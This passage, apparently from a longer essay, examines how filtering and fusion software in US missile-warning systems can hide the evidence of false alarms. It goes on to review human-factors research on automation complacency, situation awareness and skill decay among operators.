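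Filters then remove signals that are strong enough but don't behave like the expected target, even though different users may be looking for different targets. The Air Force built DSP to detect ballistic missiles, but in the 1970s the satellites also began to pick up Soviet Backfire bombers using their afterburners. The Space Review's *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 3)* recounts that the bombers moved across the sensor so slowly that they became known as "Slow Walkers". The US Navy, whose carriers they threatened, sent a team to the Australian ground station in 1983 to see what data it could use. The satellites also detected meteors exploding in the atmosphere. Military users had no interest in these, but scientists later asked for the data to study the risk of asteroid impacts. A filter that kept only ballistic missiles would have removed both the bombers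 and the meteors.

Tracking joins the surviving detections into paths. A DSP satellite swept each place once every ten seconds, so software had to determine whether a spot on one sweep was the same object as a spot on the next. The software keeps one way of joining the detections and discards the alternatives, along with any detection it didn't join to another. It may merge two missiles flying close together into one track, or join a few unrelated glints into a track of an object that never existed. In September 2026 the Pentagon asked industry for new software because existing tools still "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects", as Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*.

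Next, software or an operator gives the track a type, such as a particular class of missile. A track that fits one class only slightly better than another gets the same label as one that fits perfectly. According to The Space Review, two ageing backup DSP satellites had misidentified several launches by April 1984. DSP also sometimes mistook a burning oil well or a fighter's afterburner for a launch, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Watch, High and Low*. The 2011 instruction lists "event mistyping" among the expected errors and warns that a type "prompts certain actions at the operational and strategic levels".

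Filtering and typing can also remove the context that would expose a false alarm. Suppose sunlight glints off a bank of cloud, as it probably did in the 1983 Serpukhov-15 incident, and produces forty bright spots, five of which look enough like launches to pass every test. An officer who saw all forty would probably think of glare, but the filtered display shows only the five that passed, labeled as missiles.

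The last step, correlation, matches reports from different sensors and combines them. Hayes quotes a passage explaining that warning messages travel by two routes, a fast one and a slower one meant to survive an attack. As part of this step, software at the correlation centre deletes the second copy so that nobody processes the same message twice. This is sensible, but the second copy could also show whether a fault had corrupted the first on the way.

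A bare fused count also doesn't show which sensors contributed to it. This is probably the most serious loss for an officer looking for errors, because a count of 200 missiles looks the same whether the radars have confirmed all of them or none.

### The balloons of early 2023

NORAD watches for aircraft as well as missiles, and February 2023 brought a rare public example of what a filter can hide in its air-defence radar data. On 4 February an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, about 200 feet tall, off South Carolina. NORAD had tracked that balloon as it approached Alaska. Two days later, NORAD's commander, General Glen VanHerck, told reporters about four earlier balloons that had approached or crossed the United States, saying "We did not detect those threats" (transcript in Erickson, 2023, *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command*).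 Intelligence agencies had identified those balloons afterwards by other means.

Within a week NORAD had found three more objects, over Alaska, Canada and Lake Huron, and fighters had shot them down. VanHerck explained the increase at a second briefing, which Erickson (2023) also posted, under the title *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*. Radars "filter out information based on speed," VanHerck said. NORAD can set a range of speeds, called a velocity gate, and the radar drops echoes from anything slower. NORAD can also filter by altitude. These filters are meant to remove clutter such as birds and weather, but a balloon drifts at the speed of the wind, so a gate that removes slow clutter can remove balloons too. After the Chinese balloon, NORAD adjusted the gates, and small, slow objects began to appear.

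The evidence that the filters were the cause is good but incomplete. VanHerck credited both the new settings and a "heightened alert" among the people watching. Melissa Dalton, the Pentagon official who shared the briefing, said only that the radar changes might "at least partly" explain the new detections. VanHerck called the failure to detect the four earlier balloons a "domain awareness gap" and declined to go into detail. Filters may have hidden those balloons, or the balloons may have passed through gaps in radar coverage.

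An operator's attention and skill make no difference when a filter removes an echo before it reaches the screen. Someone has to go back to the recorded data to find it. NORAD's deputy commander told Canada's parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that staff had re-analysed data after the Chinese balloon and then lowered the gate to detect slower objects with weaker echoes. They had days to do this, but a warning officer may have only half an hour before a missile arrives.

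The deputy commander also said that a lower gate brings more false contacts, since a radar can detect birds or even dust in the wind. Scott Clancy, a retired Canadian general, said in PBS's *U.S. reveals new details about flying objects and decision to shoot them down* that unfiltered radar data can overwhelm operators.

The Lake Huron object shows how hard the extra contacts can be to handle. On 11 February, NORAD's radars picked up something in Canada about 70 miles north of the border, and VanHerck sent fighters to look for it over Montana. They reached the area shortly before dark and found nothing. The radar operators then lost the track, which civilian air traffic controllers had never picked up, and NORAD called the contact an anomaly. Hours later an intermittent contact appeared further east, which VanHerck thought was probably the same object. A fighter shot it down the next day,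 although no one knew what it was. Dalton pointed out that companies and research groups fly harmless objects at those altitudes.

The balloons show that a filter depends on someone's earlier idea of what a threat looks like. NORAD had tuned its radars for long-range aircraft and then for cruise missiles, not for balloons. Missile-warning radars are designed to detect much faster objects, so the balloons are no evidence that those radars would miss a warhead.

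### What merging gains

The clearest benefit of filtering and merging is fewer false tracks. Space Systems Command's *Inaugural Fight Tonight winning innovation project currently in software development* reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real one. Those figures imply only five or six real events a month. But the Buckley squadron's commander spoke of about 1,000 missiles in 2020, so the figures probably count different things. Even so, 6,500 events a month is one every six or seven minutes, and nearly all of them are false. A crew that had to study the infrared image behind each event would have little time for anything else.

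Combining sensors can also reveal things that no single sensor would, because two signals that are each too faint to report may be strong enough together. This works only if the software combines the signals before either sensor applies its threshold, because merging finished reports cannot recover signals the sensors have already discarded.

NORAD has used merging to recover neglected data. In Air Force Times' *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats it used to miss* (2021), VanHerck described Pathfinder, a programme that uses machine learning to combine military, commercial and other government data that analysts had previously "left on the cutting room floor". His example of the earlier problem was a gyrocopter, a tiny one-person aircraft, that flew into Washington in 2015. It landed in the grounds of the Capitol, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Learning to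 Track Low-Profile Aircraft*. NORAD had not seen the whole picture because the data was in separate systems. An officer with only unmerged displays can therefore miss things too.

The third gain is speed. Software can match a satellite report to a radar track in seconds, whereas people comparing them by telephone in 1980 took minutes. An officer who receives a good fused assessment early has more time to check it, if there is other information to check it against.

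### A worked example

A small calculation shows how useful a separate sensor indication can be. The numbers are illustrative, and the real odds of an attack on an ordinary night are surely much lower.

Suppose the odds of an attack, before any alarm, are 1 to 1,000, and the fused alarm sounds in 99 percent of attacks and 1 percent of other cases. The alarm is then 99 times more likely to sound if there is an attack than if there isn't. When it sounds, multiplying the odds by 99 gives 99 to 1,000, a probability of 99 in 1,099, or about 9 percent. Although the system is very accurate, any given alarm is probably false because attacks are so rare.

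Suppose the officer can also see a sensor indication that does not pass through the fusion software. Because sensors sometimes miss things, it might be blank in, say, 2 percent of real attacks. It would be blank in 98 percent of false alarms caused by a fault downstream of the sensor, such as test data or a bad chip. A blank therefore cuts the odds of an attack by a factor of 49, to about 2 to 1,000, and the probability falls from 9 percent to about 0.2 percent.

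If the fault is in the sensor itself, however, seeing the satellite's indication barely changes the odds that an attack is real. Glare that fools the satellite lights up its indication as well as the fused alarm, so the officer sees a lit indication in nearly all real attacks and nearly all false alarms. The table shows the same calculation as counts, starting from 100 attacks and 100,000 occasions with no attack.

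| What the officer sees | Real attacks | False alarms | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fused alarm alone | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Alarm and blank indication, all faults downstream | 2 | 980 | 0.2% |
| Alarm and lit indication, all faults downstream | 97 | 20 | 83% |
| Alarm and lit indication, all faults in the sensor | 97 | 980 | 9% |

An officer on duty would not know which kind of fault to expect. If each kind caused half of all false alarms, a blank display would still cut the probability of an attack to about 0.4 percent, while a lit one would raise it only to about 16 percent. A blank display would therefore be much stronger evidence of a false alarm than a lit one would be of an attack.

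These calculations hold only if the sensor is working and should have detected something by now. The northern radars would detect nothing in the first minutes of a real attack by intercontinental missiles, so a blank reading then would not help the officer judge whether the alarm was false. The calculations also require the indication and the alarm to be separate pieces of evidence. If the software computed the alarm mainly from that one sensor, a lit indication adds little evidence beyond the alarm itself.

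A single probability gives an officer no means of testing the software that produced it. Software could do this arithmetic better than the officer, and good fusion software would lower its estimate if the radars were blank. If its model of the sensors were right and nothing had gone wrong inside it, the probability could contain everything the officer needed to judge whether an attack was under way. But in November 1979 the false data were in NORAD's computer, and a more sophisticated calculation on the same corrupted inputs would also have been wrong. A separate indication is useful because it lets the officer check the software's output against data the fault has not affected.

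### Three ground stations become one

For most of the DSP years, the satellites sent their data to ground stations at Buckley in Colorado and Nurrungar in Australia, and from 1982 also to a smaller one at Kapaun in Germany. According to the AU Space Primer, the crew's operations centre at the Colorado station was separate from the sections that received and processed the satellite signal. These crews were close to the raw data, but computers had apparently usually sifted it before they began work.

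The 1991 Gulf War increased the demand for merging. Commanders in the field wanted one report on missile activity in their area, and in March 1995 the Air Force opened a centre called ALERT that combined data from all the DSP satellites and other sources. ALERT was one of three systems that could report the same launch to forces abroad, so the military adopted a procedure called "first detect, first report" to limit duplicate reports. Commanders received fewer conflicting messages, but presumably also fewer independent assessments of each launch.

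The Air Force then consolidated the work at Buckley. Nurrungar closed in October 1999, and its data went to Colorado instead. In December 2001 a new Mission Control Station at Buckley became operational, replacing three strategic warning centres and ALERT. The U.S. Space Force fact sheet *Space Based Infrared Systems (SBIRS) Mission Control Station (MCS)* says the change cut the staff needed to run the system by more than 900 people, or 58 percent. That would leave about 650. The fact sheet presents this as an improvement because users now received "a single, unambiguous report".

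The 900 figure is easy to overinterpret because the fact sheet does not specify how many of them had evaluated sensor data and how many had maintained computers or guarded the gate. Some of the saving came from replacing old equipment. Nextgov's *Missile-detection system strikes gold* describes how 17 servers and 42 workstations replaced an IBM mainframe, with a display that worked much like Microsoft Windows. A manager at Northrop Grumman, which wrote the processing software, said the software turned heat signatures into useful information such as the type of missile. The contractors trained the new users for about four months.

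Consolidating the data in one place let the new station combine the views of several satellites faster and more accurately than the old system could. But crews in different countries, with different computers, no longer processed the data separately. Where two satellites watched the same area, those crews might have disagreed about what they had detected, and the disagreement could have been a warning that something was wrong. Neither account mentions such a case, so the loss may have been small.

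### Two presses of a button

The 2011 instruction is the best public account of what operators did after the consolidation. The Mission Control Station fused satellite data into event reports, and an operator then had to release each report on a missile aimed at forces abroad. Releasing a report in peacetime took two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, but the site commander could drop the second action in a crisis.

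According to the instruction, the rule exists "to reduce the potential for inadvertent releases". Hayes goes further and treats the two actions as a way to stop a detection from going out before anyone has validated it, but an operator can press a button twice without looking at anything in between. Hayes quotes nothing that specifies what evidence the operator had to examine first. The rule is also for regional warning and may not have applied to warnings of an attack on North America.

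The instruction's names for errors suggest some of the pressures on an operator. Failing to release a report of a launch that met the criteria was a "mission failure". Releasing a report of a launch that never happened was a "false report", and the site had to send a cancellation and call the people who had received the report. An operator who was unsure had a reason to release a report, because they could correct a false one within moments but might not get a second chance to report a missed launch.

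Other people could still catch the mistake. The Missile Warning Center, which received the sites' reports, had to use "all available information" to decide whether the data were real or false. It joined a voice conference with the commands at risk and the site that had first detected the launch. If data lines or the computers at Cheyenne Mountain failed, sensor sites could read their event data aloud over the telephone. So command-post officers could question someone closer to the sensors, though under the regional rules the centre also had to pass on a worst case.

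A Space Operations Command directive (2022) still assigns most space warning units the task of operating the sensors as part of the national attack-warning system. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026) describes an operations floor at Buckley where, when an alert arrives, tracks fill the screens and everyone watches them. A track is already the product of thresholds, filters and matching. It is unclear from the account whether a crew member can click on a track to see the underlying infrared image.

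### Filters trained on old alarms

In September 2026 the Space Force moved the last two DSP satellites, which the earlier crews had used, into a graveyard orbit, as Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*. Until then the United States had two generations of infrared sensors, and a design flaw in one would probably not have appeared in the other. This gave only limited protection because data from both went to the same ground station and sunlight could cause false readings in either. New satellites will eventually join SBIRS, but the first had already been delayed from fiscal year 2025 to 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System*.

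On 23 September 2025, a squadron at Buckley accepted new data-processing software from the FORGE programme. Space Operations Command says the software will serve both SBIRS and its successors in several kinds of orbit. More satellites produce more tracks, both real and false, so better filters are needed.

Northrop Grumman has developed software for SBIRS that uses machine learning to separate likely launches from false events before operators see them. Engineers train it on past examples instead of writing every rule by hand, and it examines dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude. The project appears to have begun as a winning entry in a Space Force innovation contest, with a plan to train the algorithms on logs of past operations. Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the software would enter operational use in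 2025, and C4ISRNET gave a similar date for delivery. There seems to be no public confirmation that it did.

If there are 1,200 false alarms for each real launch, a filter that removes 80 percent of them leaves 240, which would save crews a great deal of work. Judging the filter also requires knowing how many real launches it removes and how it handles events unlike any in the logs. The logs contain thousands of ordinary false alarms and many real launches of one or a few missiles, but no nuclear attack. The filter could therefore be excellent on ordinary days but unreliable during an attack, and crews could not tell this from its ordinary record.

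A filter can reject data without hiding it. *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* describes a research tool for infrared satellite data whose dashboard includes both a false-data filter and a way to compare a track with earlier ones. The researchers trained the tool on synthetic data and tried it with six Space Force satellite operators. The test was small and the tool is not a warning system, but it shows that one screen can offer both automated filtering and a way to examine the data.

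The September 2026 software request from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, goes further than filtering. Peck writes that the software, called the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine, would fuse live video, satellite images, radar feeds and intelligence reports. It would find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone" and issue "confidence-scored alerts". Results should appear within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably within two. The alerts could go to an analyst who makes the decision, to a person who supervises the machine, or straight into automated systems.

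A confidence score restores some of what a bare count leaves out, since an officer can tell 60 percent from 99 percent. But the officer has to know what the percentage measures. In the worked example, the alarm detects 99 percent of attacks, yet the probability of an attack once it sounds is only 9 percent. An officer who confused the two would overestimate the danger elevenfold. The score also depends on the same software and data as the alert, so both can be wrong together, as when Thule's computers reported an attack with 99.9 percent certainty after the radar detected the moon.

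This is a request for proposals, so the system may never be built as described. Peck's account of the request does not mention nuclear attack warning, and software for tracking threats in space might never be used in NORAD's command posts. The request does include displays that front-line operators can read. Peck's account does not make clear whether those displays would let an operator open the radar return or infrared image behind an alert and see which sensors had detected nothing.

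The same uncertainty applies to the systems already in use. It is public knowledge that Buckley's crews work with tracks, that the station fuses satellite data, and that dual phenomenology still requires both infrared and radar. The current screens at Cheyenne Mountain and Strategic Command are secret. An officer there may still see separate satellite and radar indications beside the fused result, as officers did in 1980, or may have to telephone a site for them.

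## How supervising a machine weakens awareness

If the screen still shows separate sensor indications, officers can use them to catch a false warning only if they look at them and understand what they mean. Supervising a reliable machine can make officers less likely to do either. Skills take months or years of disuse to fade, but people can lose track of a situation within a single session, even when their skills are fresh.

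In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris set out three likely causes of this quicker loss. People who watch a machine become less alert, or trust it so much that they stop checking it. They take information in passively instead of working with it. The machine also changes their feedback, so they no longer get some of the cues they saw or felt while doing the task themselves. These causes overlap but call for different remedies. Shorter shifts might keep an officer alert, for example, but would not restore a sensor reading that the software had hidden.

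### Noticing a fault while steering or watching

In *The Internal Model*, a study of 18 students in the late 1970s, Kessel and Wickens compared people who controlled a simple system with people who watched an autopilot control it. Those in control used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target. Four to six times in each 150-second trial, the computer changed how the cursor responded to the stick, which made it much harder to keep steady. The students had to press a trigger as soon as they noticed. The watchers had to detect the same changes while a simulated autopilot steered.

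The experiment put students into three groups of six and lasted six days. One group steered for three days and then watched for three, another did the reverse, and the third watched throughout. In the first three days, the students who steered noticed the changes faster and more accurately than those who watched. Differences that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The advantage was about five times as large as in an earlier experiment in which the same people had both steered and watched.

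The second half of the experiment tested whether the benefit of steering carried over. Students who had steered for three days were better at watching than students who were watching for the first time. Students who had watched for three days and went on watching did no better than beginners, and those who switched to steering had at most a small advantage, which was gone by their second day of testing. Kessel and Wickens concluded in the published version, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (1982), that people with manual experience rely on different cues when they monitor.

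This result supports the idea that people should learn to do a job themselves before they supervise a machine that does it. But it is weak evidence for policy, because the benefit was barely statistically significant and nobody checked whether it lasted more than a few days. It is also unclear what the students had learned. Someone who is steering can feel a change through the hand and can move the stick to test a suspicion. Kessel and Wickens therefore expected people to get worse at noticing changes when the joystick's resistance was removed, but *Is Something Wrong?*, Gawron's (2019) review of research on detecting failures, reports that they did not. The students who had steered first also kept their advantage while watching, when they had no stick to feel.

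Other experiments found the opposite. Gawron describes one by Ephrath and Curry in which 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft in zero visibility. The pilots took longer to detect a failure in a part of the flight path they controlled by hand than in a part the autopilot controlled. Every failure they missed was in a part they were flying themselves. The work of landing blind presumably left them little attention for anything else.

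Gawron cites a suggestion by the engineer William Rouse that could reconcile the two results. Controlling a system helps a person detect failures if the task provides useful cues and leaves enough spare attention to use them. Otherwise, it is just extra work, so on this view watching a system is not always worse than controlling it.

### Attention that drifts

Vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare signals, lasted only about half an hour in the experiments Bainbridge cited. Complacency is a different problem, because even an alert operator may stop checking a machine that has always been right.

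*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes an early demonstration of complacency by Parasuraman and colleagues. Non-pilots had three jobs in a simple flight simulation: keeping the aircraft on track, managing the fuel and watching for engine malfunctions. When they did all three themselves, they detected about 70 percent of the malfunctions. When automation took over the engine monitoring and they only had to catch what it missed, they detected less than 40 percent, according to Gawron. Pilots did somewhat better but still detected less than 60 percent.

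The loss disappeared when supervising the automation was the only job. People could still see the malfunctions, but when they had other tasks, they moved their attention to the ones that seemed to need it more. That is a sensible way to divide attention if the machine is usually right, but it makes people more likely to miss the few errors the machine makes.

People supervising a machine can also stop paying attention to the workstation altogether. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, had 16 people supervise an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles. Each person did two sessions of about 50 minutes on separate days. The autopilot chose the wrong way around an obstacle in 5 of 67 cases in one session and 27 in the other. About every two minutes, the researchers used a second screen to ask participants where their attention had just been.

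People reported thoughts unrelated to the task, such as a memory or their last meal, in 30 percent of answers in the first ten minutes and 47 percent in the last ten. Another third of those later answers were loosely related to the task, such as how well the person was doing. In the remaining answers, less than a fifth, people were concentrating on what the autopilot was doing.

The researchers had expected minds to wander more when the autopilot was reliable. Participants trusted the reliable version more, but their minds wandered about as often with either. With 16 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. If the result holds, reminding officers of past errors may do little to keep their minds on the screen.

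In a simulator experiment by Casner and Schooler, described in the 2017 review by Gouraud and colleagues, pilots flew approaches with varying levels of automation. When they had more automation and did not need to interact with the system, they tended to think about unrelated matters instead of planning the rest of the flight. The experiment tested the claim, often made by designers to justify automation, that it frees people to think ahead.

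In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) used eye movements to distinguish two ways of losing attention: drifting off during a long wait and tiring over a whole session. Twelve people spent about 90 minutes watching an autopilot on a simplified cockpit display. Every 8 to 92 seconds, the autopilot made a significant change in altitude, speed, heading or flap position, and they had to judge whether the change obeyed a simple rule.

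People responded more slowly after longer waits, but only by about a quarter of a second between the shortest and the longest. They were right 90 percent of the time, and the length of the wait had no clear effect on accuracy. These results may understate the harm of disengagement, because the analysis left out the trials in which people gave no answer. Those trials, about a tenth of the total, most resemble an operator failing to notice something.

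After a long wait, people's eyes moved around the display less and rested longer in one place. As the session went on, by contrast, people blinked more often and for longer, and their eyelids may have drooped a little. Despite these signs of tiredness, their responses did not slow down over the 90 minutes. When Ficarella and colleagues used eye movements to predict whether a person's next response would be fast or slow, the best prediction was right 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

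An eye tracker in a command post could therefore show that an officer had stopped looking around, but it would give little indication of whether the officer would miss something. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, a critical review of such methods, similarly argues that a credible measurement does not necessarily identify a person's mental state, and that identifying the state does not necessarily predict harm.

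### Understanding less of what is on the screen

An operator can be alert and looking at the right display but still understand less than someone who did the work. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in memory experiments, where people remember an answer better if they worked it out than if they only read it. Wickens uses this finding, called the generation effect, to explain why operators lose track of what a machine has done for them.

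Endsley and Kiris tested the idea with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, helped people choose between routes. Some participants made every decision themselves, some shared the decisions with the system, and some only watched it decide. The system then failed, and everyone had to choose without it. Endsley and Kiris measured how long the choice took and asked questions to test how much each person knew about the situation.

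Participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had kept more control over the decisions had kept more awareness. People who had watched the system decide mainly lost understanding. They still knew the basic facts but had a poorer grasp of what those facts meant for the decision they faced. If they had stopped paying attention, they should have missed the facts too. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause.

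Kerstholt and Passenier found a similar effect in people diagnosing faults in a ship's systems. As Gawron describes it, 30 maritime students each used one of two computer aids. One made them enter readings from the affected systems before it offered a diagnosis, and the other did everything automatically. Both gave the same advice, but the students with the fully automatic aid took more wrong actions. After the researchers removed the aids, the students who had been entering readings approached new problems more systematically. Entering the readings seems to have kept them thinking about the fault.

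Feedback is the third cause on Endsley and Kiris's list. The 2017 review by Gouraud and colleagues gives the example of an airliner that crashed near Mont Sainte-Odile in France. The pilots had selected the wrong units for the descent, and the aircraft came down far more steeply than they intended. The unit appeared on the selection button but not on the display, so the pilots could not see the mistake from the number they were watching.

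A machine that fails without obvious signs also gives poor feedback. Gawron reports a simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues in which the autopilot failed during the final approach. Pilots missed 5 of 216 failures in which the autopilot slowly pushed the aircraft off course, but 39 of 216 in which it stopped working. Without a caution light, they took about 7 seconds to notice the first kind of failure and 16 seconds to notice the second. A missile-warning sensor that stops working on a peaceful night is an extreme case of the second kind.

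### Does more automation mean worse recovery?

If passive supervision causes the loss, people should recover less well from failures as the machine does more of the work. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues looked for this pattern in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), which pooled 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. With more automation, people performed better and had less work as long as the machine was working. But their situation awareness fell, and they did worse when the machine failed. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, since a taller tree falls harder.

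Onnasch and colleagues found that, across the four stages of automation, harmful effects on people were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. People whose software only analyses information still have to think about what to do, but once it also chooses the action, they can get through an ordinary day without thinking much about the situation.

An experiment with a simulated robotic arm, which Wickens described in the NASA talk, illustrates this problem. Steering the arm was difficult because people had to combine the views from three cameras. Some did it unaided, some followed a guiding line on the screen, and some supervised an autopilot that followed the line for them. The automation worked perfectly during several hours of practice and six trials. On the seventh trial it had the wrong coordinates, so the line led the arm into a table, and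 the proximity alarm also failed. People supervising the autopilot had performed best while it worked, but they performed worst when it failed. The guiding line had also improved performance while it was correct, and it did very little harm on the last trial.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, found an effect in the same direction with many more people. They trained 204 students to prevent collisions in a simulated air-traffic task, then gave each student one of two kinds of automation. One highlighted pairs of aircraft that might be in conflict and left the student to decide, and the other resolved conflicts by itself. Both kinds of automation missed the same 6 conflicts out of 30. Students with the highlighting resolved those 6 faster than students with the other kind.

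The researchers also asked the students every three minutes how they felt. Students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when they felt more tired or more heavily loaded than usual. They resolved more when they trusted the automation more than usual, the opposite of what would be expected if trust led to complacency. In an earlier study by the same team, however, rising trust was associated with slower responses. Trust alone therefore seems a poor predictor of who will recover well.

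The evidence that more automation makes recovery worse is stronger than the evidence for why it does. In the talk, Wickens acknowledged that the loss of situation awareness across the 18 experiments was weak but statistically significant. A correlation between low awareness and poor recovery does not prove that one caused the other.

### The dispute over nuclear operators

Most of these participants were students or had only a few hours' practice, so experienced professionals might behave differently. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested this with working nuclear operators in a realistic power plant simulator. Eight three-person crews each went through four scenarios, with a different degree of automation helping them carry out a checklist each time. A valve failed in every scenario. Crews handled the fault no worse with more automation than with less.

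Jamieson and Skraaning take this as a sign that laboratory results may not apply to complex workplaces at all. In their view, simple and complex systems "differ in kind as opposed to degree", and complex ones behave in essentially unpredictable ways. They prefer to study such workplaces directly and draw design principles from what they observe.

Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 that the valve had failed but the automation had not, that the measure of situation awareness was unvalidated, and that the sample was small. They also objected that the study did not compare normal and abnormal conditions, and that Jamieson and Skraaning had played down the operators' own ratings, which were clearly negative about the highest degrees of automation.

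In a separate reply, Endsley rejected the first objection and largely accepted the rest. Automation in real workplaces often goes wrong because something it depends on has failed, so a stuck valve was a reasonable test. But the awareness measure relied on operators judging, at the end of each scenario, how important eight plant readings had been. By then they might have worked out what had happened, so their answers would be weak evidence of what they had understood when the valve failed.

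The small sample is probably the most serious weakness. With eight crews, a standard comparison of two conditions has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across the crews. That is a very large effect for this kind of research, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. After the first valve failure, the crews would also have expected another, and surprise is a large part of why a first failure is hard to handle.

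Endsley also pointed out that the crews were working through a checklist with nothing competing for their attention. In the engine-monitoring experiment, complacency disappeared under those conditions. Automation can even improve situation awareness by giving people time to take in more information, and Endsley lists *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) among the studies that found this gain. The gain tends to disappear when people have other tasks.

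Endsley's own evidence on professionals is not much stronger. The best of the studies in the exchange had 20 experienced air traffic controllers use software that detected conflicts. They did better with the software than without it when it worked, and somewhat worse when it was unreliable, but the second difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.14). Endsley cites two smaller studies whose results also leaned in the expected direction without reaching significance. Small studies with such uncertain results can neither establish an effect nor rule one out.

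Endsley classified 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation and judged that in 58 percent of them the crew was out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. These cases show that this happens to experienced professionals in real cockpits, but not how often, because they exclude flights on which the crew noticed and corrected the automation's mistake.

Endsley says the lumberjack effect is probabilistic, so a few contrary results do not refute it. That is a fair reading of a pattern with many known exceptions, but it makes the claim less useful to someone designing a command post, who would need to know how much the probability rises for trained officers with other duties. Neither side has estimated this. The trade-off is well supported for newcomers doing fairly simple tasks, but plausible and largely unmeasured for experts.

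### Watching for an attack that never comes

In the experiment closest to a warning officer's job, people judged things instead of steering them. Fuld, Liu and Wickens (1987), in *The Impact of Automation on Error Detection*, gave nine people a decision-making task they could do manually or leave to automation, with identical errors to find in both cases. People were better at telling errors from correct decisions when the task was automated. When they worked manually, they were more reluctant to report an error and found the work more demanding.

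Nine people are too few for a firm conclusion, but Rouse's suggestion would explain why the result differs from that of the joystick experiment. Making a judgement by hand gives a person no extra feel for a fault, and it uses up attention that could have gone into checking. An officer who had to process every infrared track by hand might therefore catch fewer errors than one who let software do most of it. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) likewise lists spotting rare, unexpected events among the things people do badly, and treats compensating for such weaknesses as a good reason to automate.

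The findings about understanding probably transfer better, since the route choices and ship faults also required judgement. An officer who has followed the night's events knows which satellite has been giving trouble, whether a test is running and what normal traffic looks like. This knowledge helped officers in 1979 and 1980. If software tracks these things and passes on only a conclusion, the officer may find the same facts on a status page but be slow to see what they mean when a warning arrives.

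The meta-analysis is less reassuring about fused sensor data than it first seems. Fusion is a form of analysis, and the harms were most likely once automation began to choose the action, but people who used analysis aids in these experiments could generally still see what the software had analysed. The students with highlighted aircraft had the whole map in front of them, and the robotic-arm operators had their cameras. An officer with only a fused count cannot see the data behind it. Standing instructions can also turn an analysis into something close to a decision, as they did for Strategic Air Command's bomber crews.

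A further difficulty is how often something went wrong in the laboratory.

| Experiment | What people supervised | What they had to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Kessel and Wickens | Autopilot keeping a cursor on a target | About 5 changes in 150 seconds |
| Gouraud and colleagues (2018) | Autopilot steering a drone | 5 or 27 errors in about 50 minutes |
| Griffiths and colleagues | Software for preventing air collisions | 6 missed conflicts in 90 minutes |
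| Wickens, robotic arm | Guiding line or autopilot | 1 failure, after 6 trials without any |

Only four missile warnings reached a threat assessment conference between the start of 1979 and the middle of 1980. Parasuraman's group found that people detected fewer of an automated system's failures the more reliable it was, so experiments with frequent failures may understate the problem. Sensor-site crews, unlike command-post officers, get a potential missile event every few minutes, so boredom may be less of a danger to them than the habit of expecting each event to be false. In an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier, frequent false alarms led maritime students to check the automated systems more often but also to take longer over each problem.

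An officer's expectations also differ from those of a pilot supervising an autopilot. The pilot expects the autopilot to be right, and so may not notice when it is wrong. A warning officer expects no attack, so a report of no attack gives the officer little reason to check whether the sensors are still working, while a report of an attack is so surprising that everyone looks at it. Drifting attention should therefore make officers more likely to overlook a dead sensor than a false attack warning.

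The false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 fit this reasoning, since officers easily noticed the warnings and needed little understanding to read the blank sensor displays beside them. Officers would rely far more on the mental picture that passive supervision erodes if a fused warning showed only a few missiles, and some sensors detected them while others stayed blank for reasons that might or might not be innocent.

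## How unused skills fade: evidence from airline pilots

An officer looking at a sensor display still has to be able to read it. Psychologists call the loss of an ability through disuse "skill decay." To measure it, they train people on a task, test them, keep them away from the task for days or months, and test them again. They divide the change in the average score by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the group's scores are. This lets them compare losses on tasks as different as typing and surgery.

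### How fast skills fade

The best-known estimate dates from 1998, when Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 results from 53 articles. Tatel (2023) reviewed their figures in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*. People retested within a day had lost almost nothing, while those retested after a year or more had lost 1.4 standard deviations. Accuracy fell more than speed, by an average of 1.02 standard deviations compared with 0.33. But half of the results came from gaps of a week or less and only 2 percent from gaps of more than a year, so the long-term figure depends on very few studies.

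Corey Tatel and Phillip Ackerman have since published a much larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), with 1,344 results from 457 reports. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, and speed by 0.06. At that rate, accuracy falls by about one standard deviation in a year, which would put an average performer below about five-sixths of a freshly trained group. People took about six and a half months to lose half of the accuracy they had gained in training, and 13 months to lose half of the speed.

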